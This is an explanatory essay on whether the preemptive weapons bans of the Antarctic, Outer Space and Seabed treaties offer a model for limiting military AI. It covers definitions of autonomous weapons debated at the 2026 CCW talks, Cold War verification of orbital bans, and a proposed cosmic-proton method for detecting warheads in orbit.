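# Banning weapons from a place and banning them from a technology: Antarctica, orbit, the seabed and military AI

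## What did the three treaties ban, and why are they compared with AI?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned some or all weapons from three places before any state had armed them. The Outer Space Treaty covers Earth orbit and everything beyond it, and the Seabed Treaty covers the floor of the deep ocean. All three treaties date from the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined each one. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite these treaties, especially the Outer Space Treaty, because they look like a precedent for limiting a dangerous technology early. Others doubt that the precedent applies, because a continent or an orbit is very different from a technology that is built mostly by civilians and used almost everywhere.

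A ban of this type is a preemptive prohibition, which states agree to before anyone has fielded the weapon or begun the practice it covers. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* calls such agreements "nonarmament" treaties and describes the space agreement as the second of them, modeled on the Antarctic Treaty. When President Nixon asked for a seabed agreement in March 1969, he said that it would, like the other two, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. Most arms control begins after weapons have been fielded. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, required the two superpowers to scrap missiles that their armies already had.

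"Preemptive" here means that a ban came before the practice it prohibits, though the weapon may be old. By 1967, nuclear weapons had existed for more than two decades and the United States had exploded one in space, but no government had left one there. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, which exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

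### What each treaty forbids

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, is the broadest of the three. Article I (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959) reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only" and bans "any measures of a military nature", including bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. Testing a new rifle would therefore break the rule just as testing a missile would. Article V also bans the disposal of radioactive waste and all nuclear explosions, including any that a government might describe as peaceful. The treaty still allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, so armed forces can help provide the ships and aircraft that expeditions need.

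Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty sets out its weapons rules (United Nations, 2002). In the first paragraph, states promise not to keep nuclear arms or other "weapons of mass destruction" anywhere in space, whether circling the Earth, on the Moon or another celestial body, or elsewhere. The second paragraph is stricter but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States must use these "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and may not build military bases, test any type of weapon or hold military manoeuvres there. This wording resembles that of the Antarctic Treaty, so the Moon has in effect the same rule as Antarctica, while the rule for orbit is narrower.

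Analysts disagree about how narrow the Outer Space Treaty's ban is. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that the treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", which is commonly understood to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that it allows states to send ballistic missiles through space toward a target. On a plain reading, the first paragraph of Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit either. Some analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes imply a wider ban.

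The Seabed Treaty, opened for signature on 11 February 1971, resembles the orbital rule more than the Antarctic one. Its parties agree not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The text, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), also bans structures and launching installations "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons", so even an empty nuclear launcher is unlawful there. The treaty does not ban conventional military equipment, such as listening devices.

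The orbital rule and the Seabed Treaty are stationing bans, which forbid putting a weapon in a given place but let states own it and keep it elsewhere. Neither made any government give up a warhead. The Antarctic Treaty goes further by banning military activity in general within its area, but it doesn't limit the weapons a state keeps at home either.

### What counts as military AI

AI is a general-purpose technology, which means it improves over time and spreads across most of the economy. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, likened it to computers and the internal combustion engine and contrasted it with "a discrete technology like missiles or aircraft". Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but engineers in private companies and research organisations develop most AI, as CNAS (2023) noted, and armed forces then adapt it.

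Military AI is therefore hard to describe by listing its parts. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This working definition is sensible, but it depends on who uses the system. An image-recognition model that a farmer runs on photographs of crops becomes military AI when an army runs it on photographs of tanks.

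The definition also covers activities with very different stakes. Logistics is at the mild end, with software that predicts which spare parts a unit will need. Target recognition is closer to the fighting. A program marks vehicles or people in drone footage for an analyst to check. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software, already on the market, that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Many such arrangements have a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

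Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is at the far end of the range of military uses for AI. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. AI could help with early warning by distinguishing a real missile launch from a false alarm, and could in principle do much more. Fujimoto and Benz point to the US military's 2022 Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. AI is central to the part of the plan that turns incoming data into information commanders can act on. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the other networks, though this is still far from letting software order a launch.

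Much of this range is already in service. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* cites the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as evidence of AI's growing role in targeting and battlefield automation, with no global control on autonomous weapons in place. It is therefore too late for a preemptive ban on military AI as a whole, whatever its merits. Five years ago, CNAS thought military adoption of AI looked less like an arms race than like the routine adoption of computers and networks over previous decades. Such gradual adoption also makes it hard to say when the chance for a preemptive ban passed, because no single event marks the change as the first bomb in orbit would have.

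### The case for the comparison

Verity Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, offered the Outer Space Treaty as encouragement to people who want rules for AI. Harding had been global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind and went on to direct a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. She wrote that many people in AI doubted governments could reach any global agreement, even on general principles, given the tension between great powers and the uncertainty about where the technology was heading. Governments faced both conditions in 1967, when the Cold War was under way and nobody had yet walked on the Moon, but they still signed the treaty. Harding described that time as "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world".

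The argument answers that pessimism, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that hostile powers never agree limits on a new technology whose course they cannot predict. Harding also drew a lesson about drafting from the treaty, which is short because its negotiators included only what they could agree on. She considered this a strength because it gave the world a basic framework before the first Moon landing. Quartz, reporting her proposal, compared the treaty's flat prohibitions with the principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI "should benefit people and the planet". A government can tell whether it has built a base on the Moon, but it would struggle to tell whether it had broken the OECD principle.

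Harding's claim is about political will, and she has been fairly careful to limit it to that. It does not depend on AI having a boundary that anyone could police. In the same post, she wrote that the lessons of the past "cannot be simply superimposed onto the present", and she listed things the treaty's drafters failed to foresee, among them private space companies and orbital debris. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of her later book *AI Needs You*, she explained that she had studied the politics of her historical cases more than their technical details. In a University of Cambridge interview, *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she called a UN treaty on AI unlikely and asked for a narrower agreement in which countries come together "to say no to the worst abuses", such as lethal autonomous weapons.

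One phrase in the book does suggest this. She writes that AI, like mid-century space, is "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who quotes the line in a review essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), considers it an exaggeration and adds that neither outer space nor AI was ever truly a blank sheet. The phrase matters because calling AI a frontier describes it as open ground that nobody has settled, which goes beyond the claim that rival governments can agree.

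### The case against

In the Quartz report, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation made the most direct reply, which was that algorithms are already everywhere and businesses increasingly run their operations on them. In the 1960s a government could promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without affecting anyone's livelihood. Khan still wanted a first treaty on AI, plus a standing body that could revise the rules, because he expected any fixed text to be partly wrong or soon out of date.

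A review of Harding's book in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, raised a political objection. Only two relatively stable powers could reach space in the 1960s, and the reviewer saw a more chaotic international order today. Like Harding's own argument, this objection concerns who has to agree.

Much of the wider dispute is about a different comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* surveys scholars who look for models of military AI control in past treaties, citing agreements on nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Each of these agreements regulates a weapon wherever it is. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field split between people who find such analogies a useful guide and people who think they distract from what is new about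 AI. He thinks a wider look at arms control would find both valuable and irrelevant parallels. Chesterman supports the sceptics by arguing that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific materials, while "AI" is an amorphous term for something with very wide uses that are difficult to contain.

Objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons apply only partly to comparing it with places where weapons are banned. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing make a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. That objection doesn't apply to the Outer Space Treaty, which sets no numerical limits. But the reasoning behind it does apply, because a ban on stationing weapons needs a location, and AI has none if it is a general capability.

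Sceptics can accept everything Harding says about 1967 and still disagree with her about why agreement was possible. If governments signed because the ban required them to give up little and its terms were clear, then she infers too much from the danger of the period. According to the U.S. Department of State, the US ambassador to the United Nations had said in 1963 that his country had no intention of putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit. If the rivals were renouncing something they did not plan to use anyway, the treaty is weak evidence that they would renounce weapons they want.

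Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe several characteristics that make AI difficult to control in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. According to CNAS's summary of the article, a complete ban on military AI is unlikely, but states may be able to prohibit or regulate certain uses. A preemptive ban would have to target uses that no one has fielded, and there may be little time to agree on one. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

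### Four tests

A closable domain is one that states can put off limits in advance because it has a clear boundary, outsiders can watch it, almost nobody is in it yet, and entering it requires a recognisable act. Each of these conditions can be tested for a use of AI as well as for a stretch of seabed.

The boundary test is whether all parties can identify the same limits to what is banned. The visibility test is whether an outsider could detect a breach without relying on the offending state's word. The presence test concerns who is already inside and what they would have to give up. The deployment test is whether breaking the ban takes a distinct act, such as a launch or an installation, that other states would recognise as a breach.

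## Where does the ban begin and end?

Antarctica has the clearest boundary of the three places. Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty applies its rules to the whole area south of 60 degrees south latitude, including the ice shelves. That parallel crosses only open ocean, so it doesn't divide any island or base. A ship's position alone determines whether it is inside the area, regardless of its design or its captain's intentions.

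The rules inside the line are less clear. The same article preserves states' rights on the high seas, so a warship may sail south of 60 degrees as it may in any other open ocean, but lawyers disagree about how much else a navy may do there. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and because the treaty leaves those claims unresolved, nobody has settled whether Antarctica has territorial waters or where exactly the high seas around it start.

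The Seabed Treaty's ban starts at the outer limit of a coastal zone twelve nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) wide. Both the width and the method of measuring it come from a 1958 convention on the territorial sea. Inside the zone, the coastal state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed. The ban still binds other states there, except beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, which in 1971 often extended only three miles. The twelve-mile limit was the result of bargaining in which the 1969 Soviet draft started the ban at twelve miles and the American draft at three.

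Outer space has no agreed lower limit. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't set one, and the United Nations committee on space has debated the question for decades without settling it. Many people use 100 kilometres, known as the Kármán line. The US Air Force has counted anyone who flew above 50 miles, about 80 kilometres, as an astronaut. In 1979 the Soviet Union proposed a legal boundary at 100 or 110 kilometres, while the United States has generally held that no boundary is needed.

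The weapons ban works anyway because its main clause applies to objects placed in orbit around the Earth, whatever their altitude. Below roughly 150 kilometres the air quickly drags a satellite down, so any object that stays in orbit is above every height that lawyers have seriously proposed as the edge of space. Altitude would have been a bad test because the ballistic missiles that the treaty allows can climb past 1,000 kilometres, higher than many satellites, and fall back to Earth without going into orbit. The lack of an agreed edge of space could matter for the clause against stationing weapons in space "in any other manner" if a craft could hover at 90 kilometres, but nobody has built one.

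Geography accounts for less of this advantage than a map suggests. Negotiators chose the limits of 60 degrees south for Antarctica and twelve miles from shore for the seabed, and could have chosen others. Geography gave them a surface on which any limit could be measured, with very little of military value close to the line. For orbit they needed no figure, because they picked an act that is physically distinct from similar ones, since an object either keeps circling the Earth or comes down. The advantage therefore owes a good deal to drafting, though the drafters were dealing with things that were unusually easy to define. AI offers no surface to measure, so a ban would need to cover some act or function with a boundary about as sharp as that of orbit. The candidate that diplomats have studied longest is a machine choosing and attacking a target.

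### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon is American. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces it to a 2012 Defense Department directive. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the current version, from 2023, under which a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The first definition is based on what the machine is able to do, while the second is based on what its owners intend it to do.

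The second definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva, decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On 4 September 2026 its group of government experts adopted a report on three years of work. The definition is in paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", with no intervention by its human operator.

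Two qualifications largely determine what the definition covers. First, a system is covered when humans have only set the characteristics of its targets in advance, but not when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The second qualification concerns lethality. Under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a system isn't excluded because it can also be used merely to injure people or damage objects. Delegations disputed this to the end. Israel and Greece wanted the words "lethal force" in the main sentence, while Belgium feared that this wording would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, according to the machine transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

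Before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put an official interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that capability governs the whole definition and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The Seabed Treaty instead uses a design test, banning structures "specifically designed" for nuclear weapons. So does the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. A capability test is harder to evade than a design test, which is narrow and leaves room for argument about motive, but it also covers equipment that nobody set out to prohibit.

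The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of the laws of war, has the shortest definition. Sari quotes it as covering weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention", with no mention of lethality. In August 2026, however, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed paragraph 25 and asked for two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. The paper illustrates the second rule with a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to normal service. A weapon told to hit the bus might do so after the soldiers have left. The ICRC would therefore accept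 a wide definition and ban or restrict the weapons it covers according to what they attack.

### Three systems, three answers

The table below applies each definition to a ship's automatic missile defence, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it) and a drone that continues its attack after losing its radio link. The last case has two rows because the answer depends on what the drone does after losing the link.

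| System | US Defense Department | CCW experts, September 2026 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Inside | Inside, on the chair's reading | Inside, but the proposed rules would allow its use against missiles |
| Loitering munition whose operator approves each target | Outside (semi-autonomous) | Outside, if approval counts as determining the target | Outside |
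| Drone that loses its link and hits the target its operator chose | Outside (semi-autonomous) | Outside | Outside, on a natural reading |
| Drone that loses its link and finds a target of its own | Inside | Inside | Inside, and banned if it looks for people |

A weapon can fall within a definition without being banned. The American directive mostly sets conditions for developing and approving autonomous weapons, and the CCW text combines prohibitions on some uses with requirements for the rest.

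The best-known ship's defence is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has operated since 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. As Sari describes it, the gun searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, with no operator input during the engagement. That meets the American definition even if a sailor is supervising and can override the gun, because the directive expressly counts supervised weapons as autonomous. On the chair's reading, the Phalanx also meets the CCW definition because it can shoot at crewed aircraft, even though its main job is to destroy missiles, which have nobody aboard. A ban in the words of paragraph 25 would therefore come more than four decades too late to be preemptive, and would prohibit a defence that many navies regard as essential.

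The loitering munition is hard to classify because operator approval can mean different things. If the operator studies the video, picks out a vehicle and orders the strike, all three definitions exclude the weapon. If the software marks a vehicle and the operator has a few seconds to agree, it is unclear whether the operator has "determined" the target or only consented to the software's selection. Paragraph 25 contains no test for telling the two apart. The hardware doesn't settle the question either. Sari lists two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, alongside the Phalanx as similar systems. The CCW exclusion applies when people determine the target of an attack, so it seems to work attack by attack. A munition with a setting that removes the approval step could therefore be outside the definition on one flight and inside it on the next.

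For the drone, the answer depends on what it does after the link fails. If the operator has already fixed the camera on a particular tank and the drone keeps homing on that tank after an enemy jams the signal, it works much like the fire-and-forget missiles soldiers have used for decades. The 2012 American directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. If the drone loses sight of the tank, searches and attacks another vehicle that looks similar, the machine has chosen the target and all three definitions cover it, although the two flights might look almost identical from the outside.

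Delegates spent much of the final week in Geneva on the cases between those two flights. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway took the exclusion to cover one highly individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group in a single place, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Norway thought the weapon would fall within the definition again if the operator named three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield. The chair's later statement drew the line slightly differently, based on whether the humans had determined the grouping themselves or had left the system to pick objects from a category. In the transcript of 31 August, Bangladesh wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every member. That wording, which several delegations credited to the Red Cross, would have brought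 a drone that picks any tank from the convoy back within the definition.

Timing also complicates the exclusion. Ireland warned on 31 August that the exclusion was a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel replied the next day that the essential question was who determined the target, and that the moment of the strike was secondary. China objected that armies have used target-activated weapons since the First World War, and that no operator can know in advance when such a weapon will fire. A strict rule about timing would therefore cover many weapons that nobody calls autonomous. Each of these points is sound, which helps explain why years of drafting had not resolved them.

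### Autonomy comes in degrees

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomous" describes a machine's functions more than the whole machine. A drone may take off, navigate and avoid obstacles by itself while a human makes every decision about what to attack. Another may need a human pilot until the last few hundred metres and then pick its own target. All three definitions handle this sensibly by covering only the selection and engagement of targets. Türkiye still stated for the record that the text's requirements on human control did not rule out automatic navigation or self-protection.

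Selection can itself be divided into steps, however. Sari argues that military targeting is a long process in which people and machines gradually narrow down the possible targets, and that even a truly autonomous weapon performs only the last part of it. The operator supplies a target profile, and the weapon searches for something that matches. If selection includes the operator's choice of a category, the machine never does all of it. The machine does all of it only if selection means finding the particular object, but that definition leaves out a large human contribution. Sari would put less weight on the list of functions and more on how the operator and the system divide the work.

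That is probably the better approach, though it can't provide a line as clear as 60 degrees south. An operator can order a drone to hit this tank, any tank on this road in the next ten minutes, or any armoured vehicle in the district today. Each order leaves more of the targeting to the machine than the last, and nothing in the technology marks the point at which the human stops choosing. Negotiators can pick a point, as they picked twelve miles for the seabed, but it would be harder to apply than a line on a chart because two honest officers may disagree about which side of it an order falls on.

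It is also unclear which components belong to the "system". The earlier CCW drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, took to mean parts that the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without it. The chair regarded "operating together" as a simpler way to express the same idea, but Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, a definition based on capability could make a general-purpose sensor part of a weapon because it might one day supply data for such an attack. The state that owns the sensor might then have to conduct a legal review of it as a weapon.

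Software that only recommends targets to a human falls outside the definition. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted that an earlier CCW draft would not have covered such decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Someone worried about AI's influence over killing might think this omission matters more than anything in the dispute over drones, because the definition is based on the act of attacking and much of AI's influence comes earlier.

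### Does vagueness matter?

Russia has made the broadest objection to wording. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that in December 2024 Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint, but opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear definition in international law. It raised the same objection to "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability".

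This is a fair description of the law. The chair nearly conceded this on 3 September, when he acknowledged that a paragraph of the report contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed or as having a shared interpretation. He kept the paragraph and added clarification, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland had already dismissed as futile the search for a "watertight" definition before negotiations.

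Treaties have used vague terms before, but in easier cases. The vagueness of "weapons of mass destruction" in the Outer Space Treaty has done little damage because governments have had few borderline weapons that they wanted to put in orbit. The laws of war forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage. No one has put a number on "excessive", and its meaning is contested all the time, but armies tolerate it because the rule guides how they fight and takes no weapon away from them. Autonomous weapons differ on both counts, because many systems are close to the line and a ban would take weapons away from whoever ended up on the wrong side of it. The reply to Russia is therefore stronger as a defence of regulating these weapons than of prohibiting them.

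Russia's alternative is no more precise. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting held days after the report's adoption, records that the Russian delegate welcomed the consensus, saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions and wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of human control. That would leave the term about as vague as it could be. The objection seems to be more about who defines the term than about its imprecision.

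Türkiye joined the same consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. So governments had attached different meanings to the text before they adopted it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the CCW's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations in November.

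## What can an outsider see?

States can watch Antarctica, but outsiders could see very little of what the treaties prohibit in orbit and on the deep seabed. Sceptics of a ban on military AI often argue that states can watch a place but not software, which overstates how well states can watch some places.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets governments with a vote in the treaty's meetings send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. Observers may inspect every station and any ship or aircraft unloading in Antarctica, and they may also survey from the air. Governments must announce their expeditions in advance and declare any military personnel or equipment they bring. Even so, inspectors have to infer what equipment is for, because a dish that receives weather pictures could also receive data for an army.

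Outsiders can track a satellite in orbit, but its exterior may not show what it carries. Trackers follow more than 48,000 objects there, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026). Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 noted that this tracking doesn't verify payloads, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). The Outer Space Treaty opens installations on the Moon to visitors from other parties, but it deliberately gives nobody a right to inspect a satellite. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

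The deep seabed is the hardest of the three to watch, because light and radar penetrate only a short distance into seawater. The Seabed Treaty lets parties observe one another's activities and requires them to consult about suspicions, but an inspection needs further agreement. Small devices can stay hidden for years. In the 1970s American submarines attached recorders to a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and the Soviets found out only after an American intelligence employee sold them the secret. A nuclear launch installation would be much harder to hide, since ships would have to carry it out, lower it into place and probably return to maintain it.

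Antarctica is the only one of the three places where an outsider can go and check directly for what is banned. In orbit and on the seabed, governments relied on noticing the work that a violation would require.

### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not inspect

When President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1960, he wanted the United Nations to verify it through inspection, but the Soviet Union routinely rejected such demands. American officials then found their own reasons to dislike inspection. Porteous recounts that the agency running American spy satellites was itself a secret, and defence officials feared what foreigners might learn if they came near its spacecraft. A committee set up under President Kennedy also concluded that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit, and it initially advised opposing a ban.

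In July 1962 Kennedy asked whether the United States could verify a ban on orbital weapons through national technical means, a state's own satellites and other sensors, instead of inspections. According to Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025), the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected because they thought an uninspected ban would let Moscow develop an orbital weapon in secret while the United States developed none. Kennedy overruled them that October. The Soviet government at first insisted that any ban be tied to the removal of American bases abroad, but it had dropped this condition by September 1963. That month an American official privately assured a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not insist on inspection, and in October the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep such weapons out of space. The U.S. Department of State explains that Washington supported the resolution without verification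 provisions because it judged its tracking systems adequate to detect launches and devices in orbit.

Officials knew that this would not detect a lone bomb. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear-armed satellites at any time, for about $50 million each. They thought the military value would be negligible, because existing missiles could deliver similar warheads more effectively and a satellite in the lowest practical orbit would fall back within a week or so. A force of five to ten reliable weapons in continuous orbit would cost about $1 billion to set up and $500 million to $1 billion a year to maintain. It would also require a series of test flights, which the agencies expected to observe at least a year or two before the Soviet Union had an accurate system.

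The Johnson administration used the same reasoning to defend the treaty. In a December 1966 paper quoted in The Space Review, officials argued that one weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. A practical system would need many weapons and a large supporting effort, and it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program". Three months earlier, the Joint Chiefs had complained that the United States could not verify the presence of such weapons in orbit. Both statements were true, because the Joint Chiefs meant individual warheads and the administration meant a whole programme. According to a February 1967 memo to the Secretary of Defense, a few weapons could go into orbit undetected, but a large number could not.

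Experience with other Soviet weapons supported this view. In *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*, an estimate from the mid-1960s, the intelligence agencies found that Moscow hid weapons best during research and development and less well once testing began. They believed it had never hidden a large deployment. They expected most new weapons to be several years into development before the West noticed them. The agencies acknowledged that they would not know about any programme the Soviet Union had hidden completely.

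From September 1966, the Soviet Union launched a series of rockets whose payloads were meant to come down before completing one orbit. According to the National Security Archive, radars could detect such launches, and listening stations, ships and aircraft could intercept the data that Soviet rockets radioed home. Time's *The Space Bomb* reports that analysts tracked eleven of these launches over 14 months. In the Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (November 1967), McNamara linked the flights to a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which would send a warhead part of the way around the Earth before bringing it down. American intelligence had noticed the weapon during testing, as the 1963 estimate predicted, but the evidence was still not conclusive after more than a year.

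### Cosmos 2553

The argument from numbers is weaker today, because a single weapon could now do enormous damage. Officials in the 1960s mostly worried about orbital bombs falling on Earth, and a handful of those would have added little to the missiles both sides already had. The worry now is a bomb that explodes in space and destroys satellites. Porteous cites a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency study finding that one low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. A state would not need a large force to do this, so outsiders might have much less of a programme to see.

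American officials have claimed since 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denies. Their suspicion centres on the satellite Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Scientific American's *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* reports that the United States alleges the satellite is helping Russia to develop a weapon but doesn't consider it a weapon itself.

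The public case is circumstantial. Live Science describes the satellite's orbit as a region of heavy radiation that most other satellites avoid. Russia has said it is testing how electronics cope with radiation, but US officials reply that the radiation there isn't strong enough for the accelerated testing Russia describes. Outsiders can track the satellite's movements closely, but this doesn't show them what is inside. They know its altitude to within a kilometre, and after seeing it start spinning in April 2025, observers came to believe that it no longer worked.

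States are also secretive about orbital weapons that the treaty allows. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, without disclosing what kind or how many. Nothing indicates that they are nuclear. Other countries had presumably been tracking the satellites that carry them, but could not have learned from tracking alone which satellites were armed.

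### Using cosmic protons to find a warhead

A nuclear warhead emits very little radiation for an inspector to detect. At 10 to 20 metres its signal barely stands out from the natural background, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026). In a joint experiment in 1989, however, a sensitive Soviet detector in a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead on a cruiser 76 metres away. In orbit, an inspecting satellite could fire a beam of particles at a suspect object and look for a reaction, but the object's owner might take that for an attack.

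Areg Danagoulian, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants to use radiation already present in space to detect nuclear weapons in orbit. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, Danagoulian (2025) calculated how this would work for a hypothetical thermonuclear bomb in the orbit of Cosmos 2553. *Nature* published the study in July 2026.

Cosmic rays from outside the solar system hit the upper atmosphere and knock neutrons loose. Some of these neutrons fly upward and decay into protons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner Van Allen belt. The most energetic protons are concentrated about 1,800 to 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator, so a satellite at 2,000 kilometres passes through them on every orbit.

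When one of these protons hits uranium, it knocks a burst of neutrons out of the metal. Danagoulian estimates the number of neutrons per proton as 50 × (*E* − 0.12), where *E* is the proton's energy in billions of electron volts. A proton at 0.2 billion electron volts releases about four neutrons, and one at 1 billion releases 44. He assumes the bomb weighs more than 100 kilograms, mostly because of its uranium casing. It would then give off about 91 billion neutrons in three orbits, or roughly six hours.

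A small satellite flying nearby would try to detect a few of the neutrons. Its detector has two panels, each 30 centimetres square, set 10 centimetres apart. The panels are made of a plastic that flashes when a particle hits it, and thin plates of diamond cover the plastic. Protons and electrons trigger both the diamond and the plastic, and the detector discards those events. Neutrons usually pass through the diamond and trigger only the plastic.

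The instrument can also use its two panels to check a neutron's direction, based on where the neutron hits each panel, the time between the hits and the energy left in the first panel. Direction matters because the atmosphere and the inspecting satellite also produce neutrons. The inspecting satellite flies below the suspect satellite while the protons are most intense, so neutrons from a bomb arrive from above and those from the atmosphere from below.

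The number of neutrons that the detector should count is

$$\bar{c} = \frac{Y}{6}\, t \,\frac{0.3^2}{4\pi d^2} \times 0.0054 \times 0.77$$

where *Y* is the 91 billion neutrons released in six hours, *t* is the observation time in hours and *d* is the distance in metres. The fraction containing *d* is the share of neutrons that reach the panel. Only 0.54 percent of those produce a usable signal, and the detector is able to accept signals 77 percent of the time, because charged particles blind it for the rest. At four kilometres, about seven neutrons an hour cross the panel and the detector counts one every day and a half. It would need 7.2 days to reach an expected count of five.

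Danagoulian chose five counts because random variation would then leave the detector with none less than 1 percent of the time. His figure of more than 99 percent confidence is therefore the chance of registering at least one neutron if the bomb is there. The chance that a satellite which triggers the detector is carrying a bomb is a separate figure, which depends on how well the instrument rejects stray neutrons. In the simulations it rejected all of them, but with a real signal of only five counts a week, even one or two strays would make the result hard to interpret. At a closer range of one kilometre, ten such detectors would need only about an hour.

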